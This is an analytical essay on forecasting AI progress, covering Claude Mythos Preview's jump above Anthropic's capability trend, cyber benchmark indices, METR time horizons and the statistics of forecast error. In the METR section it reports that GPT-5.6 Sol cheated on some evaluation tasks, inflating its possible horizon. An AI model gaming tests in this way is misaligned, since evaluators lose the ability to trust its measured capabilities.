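In its report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave b as 13.6 and h as 5.8. Starting from Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6. Starting from Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier, and assuming that Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old line, the best-fitting second line gives 1.9. A step with no acceleration would therefore have produced nearly the same range that Anthropic found. A high ratio shows that the newest model is above the old line, but it can't show whether the next model will be further above that line or the same distance above it.

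Anthropic acknowledged that its trend line has few points, but argued that the old trend was steady enough for a real departure to be visible. It estimated error bars by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and called those for Mythos Preview "quite large". Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so few could help determine its score precisely.

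The company also ran a *walk-forward* check. It recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to find out whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The system card doesn't give the results. Anthropic was most unsure about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model's lead larger or smaller.

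Anthropic attributes the jump to specific advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

Todd similarly concludes that AI assistance is unlikely to explain much of Mythos Preview's lead. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Todd thinks the true figure is nearer 1.6, following an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Because research also needs computing power, he expects a 1.6-fold gain in productivity to speed up AI progress only about 1.2-fold. The models that helped to build Mythos Preview were weaker than it, so they probably sped up progress even less.

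### Anthropic's trend and the general trend

The AECI graph that shows the break contains only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, compared the model with those of other companies by estimating its score on Epoch's own index. *How good is Mythos?* arrives at three figures:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the general trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only benchmarks that Epoch uses | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
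| A revised set with better coding tests | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

Epoch's later data support this. Epoch's fitted line for record holders since September 2024 was at about 159.6 on 7 April, so these estimates are three to seven weeks ahead of it. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

The three figures are less independent than they look. The third uses the same Anthropic scores that show a break on the company's own graph, rescaled to match Epoch's units. Todd had heard that 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correcting that would bring Mythos Preview even closer to the general trend.

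Anthropic's earlier models were behind the field, so a model can break the company's own trend while staying close to the overall trend. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on Epoch's index, about two points below the overall trend line, or nearly two months behind it. If Mythos Preview was at 161, it put Anthropic about one month ahead. A forecaster interested only in the best available AI had little reason to revise the overall trend.

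Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, accepts the comparison with other companies but still thinks Claude models should be judged against earlier Claude models. He reasons that those models did poorly on Epoch's index because of particular weaknesses, which Mythos Preview probably shares. If it no longer trails other companies' models despite these weaknesses, future Claude models should be expected to score higher too. This is a good argument about Anthropic's next models, but it gives no reason to expect faster progress at the frontier as a whole unless Anthropic keeps pulling ahead after it has caught up.

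### A larger model

Mowshowitz attributes the jump to size. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so it benefited from its size as well as from the usual improvement over time. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. He counts an unusually big training run among the most likely explanations, along with a fluke or catching up, and warns that a company can't keep increasing its spending at such a rate. He finds it less plausible that AI was acquiring general skills for long tasks, in which case the acceleration should continue.

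On this reading, progress was somewhat undersampled in model size rather than in time. If Anthropic had released models of two or three intermediate sizes, the same gain might have come in smaller steps. But those models would have had to appear within the same two months for the final result to keep its date, so the series would have risen just as steeply.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the new model performed worse than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old AECI line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as support for his view that Mythos Preview's extra height above the line came from its extra size.

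One would also expect this if Anthropic had made a discovery that it had not yet applied to its smaller models. It is nearly useless as a test of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company had used an early version internally since 24 February, and seven weeks is not long for a research tool to affect the next finished product.

### How far the answer depends on the tests

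The model's lead varied greatly between benchmarks. On two tests of computer use, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0, it was on trend or level with GPT-5.5. It was about 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. According to *How good is Mythos?*, leaving out SWE-bench Pro alone would lower the model's estimated general score by 0.9 points, about half its lead in the revised version.

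Mythos Preview's largest lead over the trend, ten months, was on the older programming test SWE-bench Verified, but this is also its least trustworthy result. OpenAI had found serious faults in 82 of the test's 500 problems, so a model that solved only valid problems could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing about 30 problems. Even if all of those were faulty, it must have passed more than 50 other faulty problems, whose tests could reject correct solutions. Anthropic maintains that memorised answers were not the main reason for the improvement, but according to the post, that is hard to reconcile with the known faults. Scores on this test had also barely moved for nearly a year, which flattened the trend and lengthened Mythos Preview's lead.

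Differences between the two indices may have a similar source. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more programming and *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes many actions by itself, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. A model that improved most at agentic work would stand out more on Anthropic's index.

### Seven months ahead in cybersecurity

Anthropic's most striking claims were about hacking. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of Epoch's usual method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

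The cyber index includes models from several companies, so Anthropic catching up to the others can't explain the lead. Even the low end of the interval is well above zero. This is the best evidence that Mythos Preview departed from a field-wide trend, though only in one kind of skill.

A general index can easily miss such a departure. If an index gave equal weight to ten fields, and a new model was seven months ahead of trend in one and exactly on trend in the other nine, the index would put the model 0.7 months ahead, far too little to notice. Neither Epoch's index nor Anthropic's is a simple average, but in both, a large gain in one field counts for less when there are many others.

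The same thing can happen within cybersecurity. The next table shows results, measured without safeguards, that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8. That model came after Mythos Preview but was still much weaker at cybersecurity.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards a full exploit, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
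| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

On CyberGym, Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by less than Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7. On the Firefox test, it scores far higher than the earlier models. An *exploit* uses a flaw to take control of a program. Nearly all the successful exploits in the original Firefox test relied on the same two flaws, so a model that mastered those two could raise its score abruptly. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models.

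*How good is Mythos?* had pooled the cybersecurity evaluations available in early May and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead, while GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. It treated the on-trend CyberGym score as the strongest evidence against a big jump. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, accounted for much of the lead in Epoch's index. If Epoch is right about CyberGym, the earlier estimate was too low because the tests could no longer distinguish the best models.

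Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also argued that progress in hacking had been mostly continuous. As Mowshowitz quotes him, scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. That is good evidence that the skill didn't appear all at once. But a score of 100% gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, so it can't show whether the last part of the rise followed the earlier trend.

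Epoch is much less sure about a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic also provided up to $100 million of free use of its models for finding vulnerabilities during those months, so the rise may reflect how hard people were looking. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

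### The early checkpoint and the April version

Observers also disagreed about the model's hacking skills because they were not all talking about the same version. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which some evaluators had tested, from the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw no advantage over GPT-5.5 were right about the version they had results for. The UK AI Security Institute later tested the April version. In three of ten attempts, it completed the harder of the institute's two simulated attacks, which no other model had completed.

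The public record has one entry for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, but inside Anthropic the model was a series of versions that improved over several weeks. If outsiders could also plot the early checkpoint, they would see the leap in cyber skill as smaller steps, with part of the rise coming before the April version. The April version would still be off the trend line, but the plot would show that the model left the trend over weeks rather than in a day.

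The size of the jump also depends on which date is used for the model. *How good is Mythos?* points out that other models enter the graphs when the public can use them, while Mythos Preview enters on the day of its announcement, although the public still could not use it four weeks later. Anthropic's earlier trend line rises 13.6 points a year, so each month's delay reduces the model's lead over that line by about 1.1 points. If Anthropic had released it generally on 9 June, the lead would have been 3.5 points instead of 5.8. Dating it by its first internal use on 24 February would increase the lead, but would credit an early version with the final version's score.

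### A time horizon of at least 16 hours

Todd preferred METR's time horizon as a check. He used the past relationship between the horizon and Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. The 80% figure would have meant six months of progress in two months.

METR's estimate for the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, at the edge of what its tasks could measure. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Over 61 days, a doubling time of 131 days would raise that to 16.5 hours, and a doubling time of 89 days would raise it to 19.3. METR's estimate is compatible with both of these and with Todd's figure of 40 hours, so it is too vague to settle whether there was a jump. METR also tested the model before its release, so the estimate may not describe the version that reached Anthropic's partners.

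The UK AI Security Institute makes its own estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete is doubling. It has revised the doubling time as new models came out, and considers it too early to tell whether the latest results are the start of a faster trend. Its caution is justified, because a trend fitted to only a few models changes whenever a strong new one is added.

### What later models added

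Later models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend, because only a faster trend would put each new model further above the old trend line than the one before it.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which scored 161.29 on the AECI, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gap above the old trend had barely changed, and Anthropic concluded that the trend since Claude 3 Opus had continued, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump. Anthropic then reported 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 in July and 161.98 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The next table compares these scores with two forecasts that start from Mythos Preview. One continues at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, and the other at 28.8, the lower of the two faster rates above.

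| Date in 2026 | Model | AECI | 95% range | Forecast after a step | Forecast on the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | – | – |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 161.3 | 163.9 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 162.9 | 167.4 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 164.4 | 170.5 |

All three later scores are closer to the forecast that assumes a step. Mythos 5 matches it almost exactly, but the ranges are so wide that such a close match is luck. By September, the scores had fallen behind even the old pace. Progress may have slowed, or there may be too few benchmarks hard enough to measure it. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds data, so comparisons between reports are only approximate.

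Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had stayed on the old line, but Opus 5 rose above it, the first model of its class to do so, and did as well as the larger Mythos 5. Whatever lifted Mythos Preview was therefore no longer confined to the Mythos models. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not read it as a further change of slope. Its report on Mythos 5.1 again found no further acceleration on the AECI, but repeated a warning from August about "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research.

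The speed-ups reported that autumn ranged from at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 to METR's 1.9. They are weaker evidence of a faster pace than they seem, because the period METR measured began in October 2025 and so includes the jump. If models arrive evenly over a year and a single step of 5.8 points falls in the middle, a line fitted to that year is 1.5 to 1.6 times as steep as the old one, even though the pace is the same before and after the step.

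A step alone could therefore produce the lowest of these figures, the bottom of METR's 95% range. Results from models released up to 1 September point to a step, which had spread across Anthropic's range of models by July and is partly explained by Anthropic catching up with the field. METR's higher estimate suggests that the slope has also increased, but that conclusion rests mainly on a few models from the autumn, some of which only Anthropic and METR have been able to examine.

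## Extrapolating from a few data points

A forecaster who has chosen the right kind of curve can still be badly wrong, for two reasons. The growth rate is only an estimate from a handful of past models, and future progress will vary from month to month in ways nobody can foresee. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how these two errors combine and tests the result on industrial records.

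### How forecast errors build up

Let y be the level of a capability counted in doublings. Each period, say a month, it rises by an average amount μ plus a random amount with standard deviation K:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + random change.

Statisticians call this a *random walk with drift*. (With monthly periods, K² is the monthly variance σ² from the earlier formula for detecting a step.) If progress in March is half a doubling above average, every later level is half a doubling higher than it would have been. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest level. METR instead fits a straight line through all its points, which amounts to treating each departure from the line as temporary. Mythos 5 continued from the new level set by Claude Mythos Preview, whereas a forecaster using the line would have expected Anthropic's next record to fall back towards the old trend.

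Nobody knows μ, so the forecaster uses the average of the last m changes. That average has a variance of K²/m. Projecting it τ periods ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². The random changes still to come add K² for each of the τ periods. If past and future changes are independent, the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With six past changes and a forecast six periods ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(6 + 36/6), or 12K². With 24 past changes, it is 7.5K². Making the record four times as long therefore reduces the typical error, the square root of the variance, by only about a fifth, from 3.5K to 2.7K. Most of the remaining error comes from variation in the six future periods, which past data can't reduce.

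| Periods ahead (τ) | Typical error with 6 past changes | Typical error with 24 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1K | 1.0K |
| 6 | 3.5K | 2.7K |
| 12 | 6.0K | 4.2K |
| 24 | 11.0K | 6.9K |

Uncertainty about the growth rate and random future changes contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. When the horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more.

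In practice K is also unknown. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is then larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. The factor is 1.67 for six past changes and 1.10 for 24, so the figures of 12 and 7.5 become 20 and 8.2. With three or fewer past changes, the expected squared error measured this way is not finite.

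### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, among them nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For the other 53, they repeatedly picked a past date, estimated the trend from the six years of data up to then, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

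The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. This is probably because yearly changes were not independent, and a good year tended to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a fraction of each year's random change over into the next. A fraction of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every distance. In the example above, it raises the variances from 12K² and 7.5K² to about 20K² and 13K². But they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, and a weighted average of estimates for separate technologies was only 0.25.

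Forecasts improved as the records got longer, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail, as we would expect if each technology had changed at a steady underlying rate. Some trends broke, but not often enough to make old data useless.

There are two reasons to expect larger errors for AI. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved, which a forecaster can't do in advance. They also found that faster-improving technologies were more irregular. The fastest in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate equivalent to doubling every ten months. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows two and a half times as fast.

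### Why more points don't settle the growth rate

The average of m changes depends on only two measurements. Every level in between enters once as the end of one change and once as the start of the next, and cancels, which leaves

estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m.

In finance, Merton's *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (1980) showed that if a record lasts L months, the estimated growth rate has a variance of σ²/L, however many measurements the record contains. More frequent measurements do improve the estimate of volatility. An investor with daily prices can estimate volatility about 19 times as precisely as one with yearly prices over the same period, but can't estimate the average return any better.

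American share prices show how slowly the uncertainty shrinks. In Merton's data for 1926 to 1978, shares returned about 8 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, with a yearly standard deviation of 20.4 points. Dividing that by the square root of 52 gives a standard error of 2.8 points. After half a century of prices, the true average is therefore known only to be between roughly 3 and 14 points. *On Estimating the Expected Rate of Return in Diffusion Price Models* (2010) notes that Merton's estimate is already the maximum likelihood estimate, the growth rate that makes the observed prices most probable.

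Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months on average, and that progress varies independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. One year of perfect measurements would give a 95% range for the doubling time of 2.4 to 12.5 months. Four years would narrow it to between 3 and 6 months. Measuring every day instead of every month would leave both ranges unchanged.

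Measurement error changes this result. If progress were steady and only the tests were noisy, extra measurements would help because their errors would average out. When progress and measurement are both irregular, extra measurements help only up to a point. With a typical measurement error of 0.5 doublings and only two measurements a year apart, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.105 doublings a month. Unlimited measurements in between would reduce it to 0.087. Over three months, they would reduce it from 0.29 to 0.17, which is still too imprecise to distinguish a growth rate of 0.25 from no growth. These gains also require independent errors, and METR's errors aren't independent because its measurements share tasks.

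Merton described another error that grows as the intervals shrink. The closing price in a newspaper may come from a trade an hour before the market closed. That hour is 0.6% of a week but 16.7% of a six-hour trading day. AI release dates are similarly inexact. If a company holds back a finished model for two months, its point on the graph is two months late. That delay hardly matters in a four-year trend, but it is longer than the usual gap between records.

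A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate only if the rate has stayed the same. If the rate has changed, the older data reflect a rate that no longer applies, and there may be too few recent data points to estimate the new one.

### METR's doubling times

METR's January 2026 table shows how much depends on this choice. The projections below start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A horizon of 167 hours is about a month of full-time work.

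| Models included | Doubling time | Projected horizon in November 2026 | Projected date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the estimate based on data since 2023. The other two estimates fall outside it. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the tasks but not about the choice of starting date, which matters more here.

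The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With METR's previous set, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. METR then increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time measured from 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models were almost the same. METR considers the new set better but thinks it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

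Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, was an early test of the three trends, which predicted horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for it. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. All three predictions fall inside that interval, so the result barely helped to choose between the trends.

### A doubling time from two models

Short windows are appealing because they use the most recent data. The shortest possible window contains two models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The horizon grew from 214 to 320 minutes in the 109 days between them. That is 0.58 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 188 days. On its own, this would suggest that progress had returned to its overall pace since 2019.

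METR's 95% intervals for the time horizon are 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the growth between the models could be anywhere from −0.9 to 2.0 doublings. The high end corresponds to the time horizon doubling every 53 days, and the low end to it halving every 124 days.

That range is too wide because both models attempted the same tasks, so part of the error cancels in the ratio. But even with an assumed correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the doubling time could be anywhere from 104 to more than 900 days.

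Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Opus 4.6 gives five models over 346 days, during which the horizon grew from one hour to 12. The average doubling time is 97 days, or 0.32 doublings a month. Growth over the individual gaps between models varies around that average enough to imply a K of about 0.33 doublings a month, some of which is measurement error. Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives a typical error of one doubling for a forecast six months ahead. The central forecast for August 2026 would have been about 44 hours, with a 95% range of 11 to 180 hours. K is estimated from only four gaps, and allowing for its uncertainty would widen the range further.

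### How scoring and curve-fitting move the horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Its software had penalised steep curves, so the fitted success rates fell too slowly as tasks got longer. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for the strongest models, which succeed at most of the available tasks, and at a shorter one for weak models. The mistake therefore made the trend too steep. Fixing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

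A fall of 20% is about a third of a doubling. Reducing the final value in a two-year record by that much would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days by only about four days. The same reduction could remove more than half of the measured growth between two models released a few months apart.

Other reasonable choices move the estimates further. METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, which is slightly better than the model actually did, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

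The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. A task is more likely to be among the longest if its time was overestimated, which makes the best models' horizons too long. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any part of the analysis.

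By June, a single scoring rule could change the result more than a year of progress would. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks, and METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

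The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. That is 13 months of progress if the doubling time is 89 days, or 20 months if it is 131 days. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest would put OpenAI's new model slightly behind Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old, while the highest would put it far above every trend line.

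### Why an S-curve starts like an exponential

So far the question has been how fast the exponential grows. But growth may also slow as it approaches a limit. A logistic curve, the usual S-curve, follows

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where H is the ceiling and t₀ is the midpoint, at which the curve reaches half of H and its growth in absolute terms is fastest. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential H × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))). If f is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, that ratio is exactly 1 − f. At 10% of its ceiling, the logistic is therefore only 10% below the exponential.

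The table assumes a doubling time of four months at the start.

| Fraction of ceiling reached | Time relative to the midpoint | Shortfall from the exponential | Shortfall in doublings | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 months before | 1% | 0.01 | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 13 months before | 10% | 0.15 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 6 months before | 25% | 0.42 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | At the midpoint | 50% | 1.0 | 8.0 months |
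| 90% | 13 months after | 90% | 3.3 | 40 months |

With error bars as wide as METR's, a model's horizon could reach half its ceiling before any single measurement clearly fell below the exponential. In practice, a forecaster would notice the slowdown even later, because a line fitted to the early data can become slightly less steep, which hides some of the shortfall.

In the two years after the logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the exponential grows 64-fold and the logistic less than ninefold. Earlier measurements can't show which curve progress will follow. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from what drives progress, such as the supply of computing power or training data. METR looked for such limits during its investigation at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but that its view of the possible obstacles had changed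 several times and it was not confident in the conclusion.

### A sigmoid whose midpoint had already passed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's older estimates for 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had reported that the midpoint of such a curve lay far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They wanted to show that the same data could support a plateau, and did not claim that their forecast was reliable.

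The two results differ largely because the fits minimised different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so early models count as much as recent ones. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives early models almost no influence. Recent horizons therefore determine their curve, and on a linear scale these rose in roughly a straight line, as an S-curve does near its midpoint. Their logistic curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but only on the scale for which Ge and colleagues had optimised it. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair.

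Later models rule out that particular curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here was June 2025. On METR's older tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes shortly before that date and Grok 4 had 109 minutes shortly after, so the ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the dataset, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 came out on the date printed on the preprint, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), is well above the ceiling.

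Ge and colleagues preferred a more elaborate model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. They proved that when several such curves are multiplied and their midpoints are evenly spaced, the product can keep growing quickly until the last curve passes its midpoint. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore look like a single exponential. In their fit, basic models passed their midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

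That model's estimates were also too low well before July. An exponential that passes through GPT-5.1 Codex Max and doubles every 196 days gives about four hours for February 2026, which is below the interval for Opus 4.6. The predicted plateau has not appeared since then either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results of November 2026, which Newsroom America summarises as showing that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but not against one at a higher level. The mathematical point also still holds, because the next source of progress may not arrive when the gains from reasoning run out.

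### The case for straight lines

Joel Becker, who has worked on METR's time horizons, takes the opposite view in *Straight lines on graphs*, arguing that AI progress is remarkably regular when plotted on a suitable scale. By his account, people come to accept this when they notice that extending the line would have given better predictions than their own, and rarely because of an argument.

He starts by assuming that AI's ability varies widely between kinds of work but improves at a similar pace in all of them. He expects writing quality or research judgment to improve about as fast as programming, with some measure of ability doubling every three to seven months, even though AI is further behind in those areas today. He doesn't believe this is literally true, and he presents his post more as an illustration than evidence.

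Becker doubts that the steeper slope since 2024 reflects a general acceleration caused by better reinforcement learning, and offers three other explanations. METR's tasks may have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train their models, since both need answers that a computer can check easily. The harder tasks may favour AI, for example by letting it consult the scoring program repeatedly. Or the change may be luck, because METR's record contained only about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a real change in the trend from noise.

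As Becker expected, luck has become a less convincing explanation as more strong models have appeared. The new results are more consistent with his concern about the choice of tasks. In one judgment task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the claim that models' ability differs between tasks, but showing whether judgment is improving as fast as programming would take at least a second round of measurements.

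Becker also modelled, with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, how the trend might change if computing power grew more slowly. Their results suggest that AI could reach major milestones substantially later. But he now suspects that AI is progressing fast enough to reach remarkable milestones before such a slowdown has much effect.

### How dated forecasts fared

Extending METR's original trend underestimated later growth. At the long-run pace of about one doubling every seven months, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.4 in the nine months after METR's paper of March 2025. METR later estimated that they had grown about sixfold, which corresponds to a doubling time of three and a half months. Growth was still exponential, but faster than the trend fitted to the whole record.

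Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake even though she tried to allow for it. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

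Growing from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to the 24 hours Cotra forecast for the end of 2026 requires a doubling time of 185 days, and growing to 40 hours requires 138 days. Two weeks after she made the forecast, METR published a revised estimate of 131 days for the trend since 2023. Extending that trend would have given 45 hours, above her 80th percentile. Her forecast was low because she gave most weight to the long record and the newer data soon pointed to a faster pace, not because she misunderstood compounding. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, given its very wide interval.

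Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, included a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 on the forum LessWrong. Another user pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. A third user added that the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of that August.

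One model was weak evidence against a whole curve, but those critics were right about the date. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes by METR's standard method. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double its recent estimates of 80% horizons, but even a doubled estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been well short of four hours.

By November 2026, the same scenario looked too slow on another measure. Mowshowitz says the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times overlaps with Greenblatt's only at 1.3, so his forecast was probably too low but is not clearly refuted.

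Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about *AI 2027*, because the growth in OpenAI's records of its own research work also fell far short of the scenario. The two conclusions don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of work. The OpenAI comparison covers only four months, which by Merton's reasoning is too short to establish a growth rate with any precision.
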